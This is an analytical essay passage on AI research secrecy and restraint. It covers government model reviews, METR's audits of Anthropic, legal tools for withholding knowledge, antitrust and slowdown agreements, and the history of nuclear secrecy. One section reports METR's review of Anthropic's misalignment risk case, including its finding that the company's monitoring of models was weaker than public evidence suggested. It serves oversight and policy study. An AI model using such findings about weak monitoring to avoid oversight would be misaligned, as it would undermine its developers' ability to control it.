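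Neither aim of secrecy gives much reason to hide most of these rules. Knowing who reviews a model, for how long and with what right of appeal would not help anyone train a better one. There is more reason to hide the tests, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass, and an enemy could learn which abilities worried officials most. The president's order already classifies the process for testing cyber capabilities. The White House has kept the rest of the rules from the public and from small developers while showing them to the companies best placed to race.

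#### What allies may use

The order also provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to advanced models. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply. RUSI, a British defence think tank, says in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the US government will see a covered model before any trusted partner does.

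Allies had already seen how quickly they could lose access. On 12 June, days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw the models from public use. Such controls may keep a powerful hacking tool from hostile intelligence services, but they also block allied users such as British hospitals. The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions could push foreign governments and businesses towards Chinese models.

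An ally that can use a model doesn't learn how to build it, but its laboratories could use a strong coding model to speed up their own research. If the purpose is to slow everyone down, an ally that gets access before release needs to accept limits on how it uses the model, as well as promise not to leak it.

#### Whether the government itself might race

The home government least needs to ask permission, and it also has reasons to speed up AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the president's promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI. A government with that aim could use what it saw in one laboratory to press another to move faster.

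The same critics argue that the review is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider launch waited for official approval. The critics fear that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. These abuses are hypothetical, but officials who decide the order of release can change who leads. A secret review could therefore make the race closer even if no official leaked a training method.

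### An auditor inside the laboratory

METR tests AI models but does not sell any, so competing companies can give it access that they would not give one another. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

An October review shows how much outsiders can add when a company shares unpublished material with them. Anthropic had published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the company's fuller internal version. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly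 because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Some of the evidence in Jurkovic and colleagues' review came from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review could correct their own view of the monitoring without seeing the examples. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing.

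Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the material to evaluators, who would publish their evidence and conclusions.

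In its next assessment, in November, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

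In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares what different readers learned about that speed-up. Anthropic said in its public report that AI had less than doubled its research speed. In private, its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions.

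#### What the conclusions give away

The figure of 1.97 is useful to a competitor even though it describes no method. Suppose two laboratories are advancing at the same pace and one doubles its speed by automating research. After six months, it has made a year's progress and gained six months on its rival. A rival that heard about this would have a strong reason to automate its own research. The example exaggerates the gain, because a company also needs chips and time to train models, so doubling the speed of its research may not double its overall pace.

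The redactions created another problem, because outside readers cannot tell whether a cut keeps a training method from competitors or spares the company embarrassment. Anthropic decided what to remove, and it had an interest in both. Its agreement with METR partly solves this. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

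An outside reader still has to trust METR. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this would be a mistake because METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

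Those ties matter for restraint in another way, because friends at a shared research centre may let technical details slip, as the experts in RAND's study feared people would at parties. An evaluator that has worked inside four competing laboratories could reveal more than an employee of any one of them.

METR has published criticism that a captured auditor might have withheld. After examining non-public material about Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR (2026) published its original review and an update, and expected the company to revise its public report to reflect the changes described in the update. This is evidence that an auditor can get a safety argument changed, but not that one could stop a training run.

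### How many people should be able to check

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that secrecy leaves too few people able to find a developer's mistakes. A handful of auditors would help, but he wants many more people to take part. He proposes that developers publish their most important internal measurements, let employees describe how the company uses its AI, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

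Critics reply that this would speed up rivals considerably. Rivals could use the measurements to identify promising research, and news of rapid progress would help them raise money. They could also train their own models on the outputs of the unreleased ones. Copying a model well takes a great many outputs, so a developer could limit this last risk by giving each researcher a small allowance and having people read a sample of the exchanges. The developer would find it harder to limit what rivals learned from the measurements.

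Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This argument is strong for adversaries but weaker for American competitors, which probably spy on one another less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. They could learn something new from a public announcement.

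The effect also depends on whether one developer discloses or all of them do. A company that discloses alone helps its rivals and gets nothing in return. If a law made every company disclose the same things, each would learn from the others, though the followers would gain most. The leader's lead would shrink, and how much this reduced safety would depend on whether the leader would have used that lead to take precautions. A disclosure rule could also hurt careful companies more than careless ones, if careful companies guard their secrets better and so have more left to reveal.

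More checkers are worth this risk only if they can act on what they find. Ten thousand researchers might discover a dangerous flaw that METR's small team missed, and outside pressure might force a company to fix it. But many of the flaws they could find would show up in the model's behaviour, so a developer could let them test the model without disclosing its training methods, and let only a few auditors examine those.

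### Choosing what to share, and with whom

One possible rule is to share only safety methods. Industry bodies would need such a rule most, because their members compete. Leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to exchange safety practices. They can safely warn one another about a new kind of attack or agree on what counts as an incident. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is a harder case, since every member would want it even if it did nothing for safety.

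One way to apply the rule is therefore to ask whether a laboratory that cared only about performance would refuse the method because it slowed work or made models less useful. If so, sharing it is unlikely to speed up the race. Rules for isolating a model during experiments and most kinds of logging could be shared under this test, but much of alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend, could not. A rule strict enough to avoid speeding up the race would therefore keep some of the most valuable safety work from the laboratories that most need it.

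Developers can also share conclusions without methods. Belfield describes an extreme example for data centres. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Judging whether a model is safe takes far more information, so somebody has to see the evidence before anyone can rely on the conclusion.

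The third answer is to show that evidence only to people who do not build models. METR fits this description better than an allied laboratory, and perhaps better than an allied government with a national AI company to support. Other candidates fit it less clearly. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open models and has trained some of its own. Anthropic requires evaluators to have no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. Those conditions protect the evaluation from bias, but they would not stop an evaluator from using what it learns in its own models or selling advice based on it to another developer.

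An agreement could also bar an evaluator from training competing models and require its staff to wait before joining a developer. The waiting period would make recruitment harder, because many people who can judge frontier models have worked at a leading laboratory or might want to. Without enough such people, the evaluator would depend on the developer to explain its own evidence.

These answers work best together. A few evaluators who do not build AI systems could examine the methods, a larger group of researchers could test the models, and everyone could read the conclusions and the safety procedures that pass the test above. The public would still have to take some findings on trust, and rivals would learn something about one another's progress.

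The arrangement would also need someone who could insist on access. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges replied that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator.

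## Which laws can keep knowledge from domestic rivals

Unlike Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a law could bind a laboratory without its consent. But Congress and presidents wrote most US secrecy rules with foreign enemies in mind.

Suppose the laboratory with the method that doubles effective compute is in San Francisco, and a rival six months behind works a few streets away. Someone who wants restraint would ask four questions about any law that might keep the method from the rival: whom it excludes, who decides, whether it covers a discovery that a private company made with its own money, and whether that company must stop using the discovery.

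### Classified and born secret

The US government classifies most of its secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009. Officials can classify information under the order only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if disclosure could damage national security. They therefore cannot classify a method that a company developed with its own money unless the government acquires it. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, so they could not use it simply to stop one American company from catching up with another.

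The Atomic Energy Act reaches further, because Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, whoever creates it. Quist points out that people without clearances could therefore make a discovery they have no right to possess. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to people who lack authorisation, but not generating it.

Officials have seldom used this power against private researchers, and companies have usually complied. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and all four did. Since 1998 only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary, acting personally and in writing, has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted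 Data. The first such decision, in 2001, covered SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers. According to Secrecy News, current and former officials recalled two other cases in which privately generated information was classified, one of them involving the laser fusion company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s.

Officials impose secrecy on most new enrichment methods only once the methods show a "reasonable potential" to separate useful quantities of material. A similar threshold for AI would leave early research open, but officials would have to recognise an important training method before its inventors told anyone about it.

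The government has only once sued a private party that refused to comply. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from interviews and public sources. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, recount the government's argument that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". In *United States v. The Progressive*, a district judge reluctantly issued a preliminary injunction. A newspaper then published essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the born-secret doctrine.

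Restricted Data covers only nuclear subjects, so the Act does not reach a training method today. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model could break the Act by giving out bomb designs, and that openly released weights containing such designs might themselves be born secret. Their argument covers bomb designs inside a model, so it would not keep a rival from learning how to build the model. A new law that copied the Act's wording would also leave a gap, because the Act penalizes ordinary citizens only if they intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or have reason to believe that this will happen. An engineer who told an American competitor about a training method could plausibly deny both.

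### Inventions that someone tries to patent

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventors in every field, but only if they apply for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. In 1978 the office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep a cipher device secret. It lifted the order within months, after a public outcry.

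A secrecy order would keep a training method from domestic rivals as well as foreign laboratories, and the inventor could still use the method privately. But a laboratory that wants to hide its method has no reason to apply for a patent, because a patent publishes the invention.

Unlike a secrecy order, an ordinary patent makes the method public, but for about twenty years the owner can sue anyone who uses it in the United States without permission. An advocate of restraint could in theory patent a dangerous method and license it to nobody. But the owner would struggle to prove that a rival was using the method in its own data centre, and laboratories in countries without a matching patent could use it freely.

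### Export controls inside the country

If an American engineer explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the United States, the Commerce Department treats the explanation as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a deemed export, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents and refugees count as Americans for this purpose.

If officials put the training method on the control list, the laboratory might need a licence to tell a Chinese or British employee about it, but not to tell an American engineer at the rival company. The rules also generally exempt published information, so the laboratory could end the control by posting the method online. This exemption makes sense for officials who do not want to police open science, but it allows what someone who fears acceleration would consider the worst outcome, in which every competitor can get the method.

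The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models disrupted the company's domestic business but did not stop American competitors from building their own models.

### Secrets that belong to a company

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner decides whom to tell, regardless of nationality. If a rival bribes an employee for a training method, a court can award damages and order the rival to stop using it. The law does allow a rival to find the method independently or work it out by studying a product it obtained lawfully.

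Trade secret protection is weakest when an employee leaves. Confidentiality agreements still bind former employees, but the laboratory has to show that someone disclosed or used the secret, as xAI found when a court dismissed its suit against OpenAI. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge cannot keep people out of a new job merely because of what they know.

A non-compete clause would avoid that problem of proof by delaying the move itself. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, makes most such clauses unenforceable. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the ban and the Commission stopped defending it in 2025, so other states still set their own rules. California's rule helps workers and new companies, but it gives employers in the state with the most valuable AI secrets the least help in keeping researchers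 away from competitors.

Employees who suspect a crime can report it in confidence to officials or a lawyer without being liable under trade secret law. A company that uses its own method to advance faster usually commits no crime, so this immunity offers little protection to an employee whose only complaint is that the company is racing.

### Who may carry on

| Legal tool | Whom it excludes | Who decides | Does it reach private discoveries? | Must the holder stop using the knowledge? |
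|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by executive order | Everyone without a clearance and a need to know | Authorised officials | Only if the government owns or controls them | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Everyone without authorised access | Congress sets the definition and the Energy Department applies it | Yes, on nuclear subjects | No, though officials have asked companies to stop |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Everyone without permission | The patent office, on a defence agency's advice | Only if the inventor applies for a patent | No |
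| Export controls | Foreign nationals and foreign companies without a licence | Mainly the Commerce and State Departments | Yes, unless someone publishes them | No |
| Trade secret law and contracts | Anyone the owner does not tell, except independent discoverers | The owner | Yes | The owner can continue, but a court can stop a thief |

Trade secret law comes closest to withholding knowledge from all competitors. It already lets the San Francisco laboratory keep a method from foreign enemies, allies and domestic rivals without official approval. But the laboratory can still use the method in its next training run the same day, or sell it to anyone a week later. Most leading laboratories are still racing each other even though they guard their methods this way.

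Export controls keep knowledge only from foreigners. If the nearest competitor is American, the controls do not affect the most dangerous part of the race, and they may make the race closer if the government presses American laboratories to help one another against China.

A born-secret law for AI would also keep knowledge from domestic rivals, unless officials cleared them for access. Officials might well do so, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it gave American companies access to Restricted Data to develop nuclear power. The state and its contractors would continue their work either way. The four centrifuge companies come closest to an exception, because they stopped their research altogether when asked, but the Commission continued its own centrifuge programme.

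Separate rules on materials also reinforced nuclear secrecy. For years after 1946 the government owned almost all the fissionable material in the country, and companies later needed licences to build and run reactors. A competitor with enough chips needs no such licence to use a training method. A law that copied the nuclear model to restrain AI would therefore need the licences at least as much as the secrecy.

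### Whether the Constitution allows it

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined how US courts might treat licensing and classification schemes. Licensing would require developers to get official approval to train or release certain models. Classification would have government agencies decide which AI research to keep secret.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code, discuss them with one another and learn them in graduate courses. Weights are a vast list of numbers used to instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. This is a problem for advocates of restraint, because algorithms are the easiest part of AI to pass on and reuse, yet they have the stronger claim to protection.

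A government order that stops people from publishing their research is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher conclude from that case that a court would allow such an order only if publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Classifying an AI paper would therefore not be enough to block its publication.

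In *The Progressive*, the government could point to what nuclear bombs had already done, but Mark and Scher (2025) found no comparable demonstration for AI. The government would find it especially hard to show that a method that only speeds up AI progress would cause "direct" and "immediate" harm, because someone must first train a model with the method and then lose control of that model. A reader of the hydrogen bomb article would also have needed the means to build a bomb, and the judge still blocked publication. But the government then dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on that decision.

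Licensing has better prospects. Courts accept licensing schemes that affect speech if officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Judges have also been willing to allow regulation of what software does. One court upheld an indictment for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, rejecting the defence that code is speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that either group in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a possible future harm might justify requiring a licence even if it could not justify banning publication.

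Developers could object that safety tests for language models evaluate the text a model produces, making approval depend on that text's content. If a court agreed, the government would have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government seldom wins under that standard, though Mark and Scher think it could win if the tests covered something as specific as help with biological weapons.

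#### Why Congress would have to act

According to Mark and Scher, no federal agency now has authority to classify private AI research or to license frontier models. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, which is nearly the opposite of restricting access to knowledge.

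Even with a new law, the ordinary procedure for making rules would be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public then has 30 to 60 days or more to comment, and a second review can take another 90 days. With a 60-day comment period, the process can take eight months, not counting the drafting. By the estimate used earlier, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result in about the same time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure, but that would also remove some of the checks on an agency with unusual power over research.

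They treat the Atomic Energy Act as proof that Congress can make a whole field of private and academic research secret. They also concede that the precedent is weaker in practice, because AI needs fewer scarce materials than a bomb and a leak can spread online within hours. In 2023, classification did not stop Jack Teixeira, a member of the National Guard, from posting Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in chat rooms.

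Mark and Scher argue for classifying AI research mainly to keep it from malicious actors and rival states. They also worry about loss of control, but they rely mostly on licensing to address it. Classification alone would not limit how fast an approved laboratory could use a secret method.

### The encryption cases

Opponents of research secrecy can point to the 1990s, when the US government tried to control encryption and largely failed. It had classed cryptography as a munition since 1954, so sending strong encryption abroad required a licence, though Americans could use it freely at home. Software companies shipped weaker versions to foreign customers and complained that they were losing business. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread around the world, and activists printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts.

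Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1996 a district court held that source code is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with him in 1999 but did not extend protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor whom the export rules kept from discussing technical details with foreign students. In that case, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do. By then the Clinton administration had lifted most of the restrictions.

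These rulings offer less protection than people often suppose. Mark and Scher note that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent and concerned code that an academic used to communicate ideas. Later courts have upheld several restrictions on software because of its function. A university researcher who discovered a faster training method would have a good claim to publish it, but a company would have a weaker claim to sell it as a product.

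Encryption companies wanted to sell their products everywhere, and many users needed strong encryption to protect their own data. But an AI laboratory usually wants to hide its training methods, so it has little reason to go to court for the right to reveal them. The First Amendment also does not stop a company from enforcing confidentiality agreements with its staff. The government can use contracts too. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review. Officials could ask for similar promises in return for government contracts or access to secret research, but this would not bind anyone who declined.

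### When rivals agree to hold back

A laboratory does not break competition law merely by deciding on its own to withhold a method or slow down, but laboratories may break it by agreeing with one another to do the same. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In comments to regulators, the Mercatus Center says the central question is whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement to delay better models deliberately suppresses innovation, whatever the laboratories' motives.

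In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense and refused to weigh safety against competition. Laboratories might also want to promise not to hire one another's researchers, to keep departing staff from taking secrets to competitors. But in 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and other technology companies over agreements not to recruit one another's employees, and the companies settled.

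On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. The plaintiffs, who pay for the companies' chatbots, argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

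The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) gives the sequence of statements. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether cooperation is legal.

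No court has yet decided whether these statements amount to an agreement. Executives can respond to the same danger in similar ways without making a deal, and they can talk about safety without promising to slow down. A conditional promise is harder to classify. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. Each company could make that promise alone, but they would probably have to cooperate to check that the others had kept theirs.

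#### Whether Washington will grant an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" in October (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already questioned the sincerity of companies that sought more regulation and an exemption at the same time. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in draft defence legislation earlier in the year, but in September the *Buist* complaint still asserted that Congress had enacted none.

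In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from its panel of antitrust experts. Most also saw no need for a special exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a proposed agreement in advance. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the leading developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and preferred regulation. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many people replied, so the answers are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a poll.

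The agencies asked for comments in February 2026 on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to create a safe harbour, meaning conduct the agencies promise not to challenge, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. This would help laboratories share test results or warnings about attacks, but the safe harbour might not cover an agreement to withhold training methods or delay a model.

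Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be limiting more ordinary cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already public, and the International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns discourage joint tests of unreleased ones. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

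The same doubts affect cooperation against foreign rivals. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information about attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models' abilities. Just Security nevertheless blames fear of antitrust law for the lack of a joint effort against the copying. A laboratory that warns its rivals about copying can still compete with them as hard as before, so the warning is much easier to defend than a promise to stop competing.

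If a statute ordered all companies to pause, they would be obeying the law and would not need to agree among themselves. The complaint in *Buist* emphasizes that no agency has compelled the conduct it challenges. No agency today has the clear authority from Congress that such an order would need.

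## Agreements to withhold knowledge from everyone

Scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to keep a dangerous discovery secret, even though no law required it. A few have gone further and asked that nobody, including their own side, develop it.

### Fission in 1939

Leo Szilard, who later blamed compartmentalization for delaying the bomb, was once the strongest advocate of secrecy in physics. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces his campaign to 1935, when he suggested that physicists show dangerous nuclear results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

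In January 1939 Szilard learned that physicists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. Only two groups were running the difficult experiment to test whether splitting released neutrons. Enrico Fermi led one at Columbia University, where Szilard also worked, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the other in Paris.

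On 2 February Szilard warned Joliot-Curie by letter that such bombs would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments". He promised to send a cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about fission research but did not mention secrecy. No cable had arrived by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

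The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. When the French paper appeared, he argued that no secret was left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a reaction could sustain itself. He also expected the French to change their minds, since the Americans could read their results but they could not read the Americans'.

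On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. This was a private way of keeping knowledge from adversaries. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to help.

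Joliot-Curie cabled back that he preferred to publish. Weart gives several reasons. The French believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would honour a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if somebody else published first. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news report had convinced them that the Washington group had already announced the crucial result.

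None of the people who defeated Szilard's plan wanted Germany to have a bomb. On 19 April Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilard that he agreed in principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question. His group had already sent *Nature* its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). After the estimate appeared on 22 April, physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

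### The committee that held papers back

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. The US government let physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard withheld a paper of his own on reactors and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to build a reputation by publishing.

In early 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, Columbia's senior physicist, eventually made the same request. German physicists later measured carbon's neutron absorption incorrectly, abandoned carbon and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would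 turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper on the idea.

Two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of Turner's process in June 1940 without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already organising a committee under the National Academy of Sciences, and he asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note of thanks. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without any government involvement.

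Breit's plan met most of the objections that had defeated Szilard's. The dates protected each author's claim to priority, the request came from a respected academy, and the fall of France had changed many minds. Nearly all important American physics papers also passed through one journal. AI has no equivalent, because researchers post papers online before any editor sees them. Leading AI companies already hide their best methods for commercial reasons, so an advocate of restraint would want them to promise not to use those methods. Breit never asked physicists for such a promise, and those whose papers he held back went on to build the bomb.

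The effect of the silence is uncertain. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone. But the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons, so the delay may not have mattered.

### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, weeks after the United States detected the first Soviet atomic test, a panel of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer considered whether America should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The panel, the General Advisory Committee (1949), expected the weapon to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs and thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years. No member present wanted their own government to make that effort.

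Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the country to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They wrote that mankind would be "far better off not to have a demonstration of the feasibility" of it. They doubted that an American programme would deter a Soviet one, and thought the large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Fermi, who had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!", now joined Isidor Rabi in calling even the knowledge of how to build the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole". The two preferred to invite other nations to join a pledge, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke it.

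This pledge was easier to police than a ban on AI research would be, because other countries could detect a weapons test. According to the General Advisory Committee, a country could not tell from theory whether a design worked and had to explode one to find out. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can learn a good deal about a training method from small experiments that outsiders cannot detect.

The committee also asked the government to declassify enough to announce that America did not wish to build the bomb, describe the destruction it would cause, and name deuterium as its main fuel. The committee still wanted to keep the method secret, and the announcement did not need to explain how to ignite the fuel.

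The public never heard that announcement, because the whole debate was secret. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how part of it became public. On 1 November 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the congressional committee for atomic energy, argued in a televised debate that there was not too much atomic secrecy. While doing so, he revealed that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and called this the "top secret" that they longed to tell the world. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 18 November.

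President Truman was furious. When David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued against the hydrogen bomb, Truman answered that they could have re-examined the question quietly if Johnson had said nothing, but that after so much excited talk he had no alternative but to go ahead. On 31 January 1950 he announced that work would continue, and secretly ordered officials to release nothing more about the bomb without his approval.

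Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman to act. The evidence is Lilienthal's diary, but Truman may have been softening a refusal, since the National Security Council had also recommended making the bomb. Johnson told viewers that a vastly bigger bomb might be possible, but not that the government's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme. Their report stayed classified for about a quarter of a century. In 1975, the physicist Herbert York judged their advice basically correct in Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The Soviet Union had already tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, and nobody can know whether it would have held back if America had.

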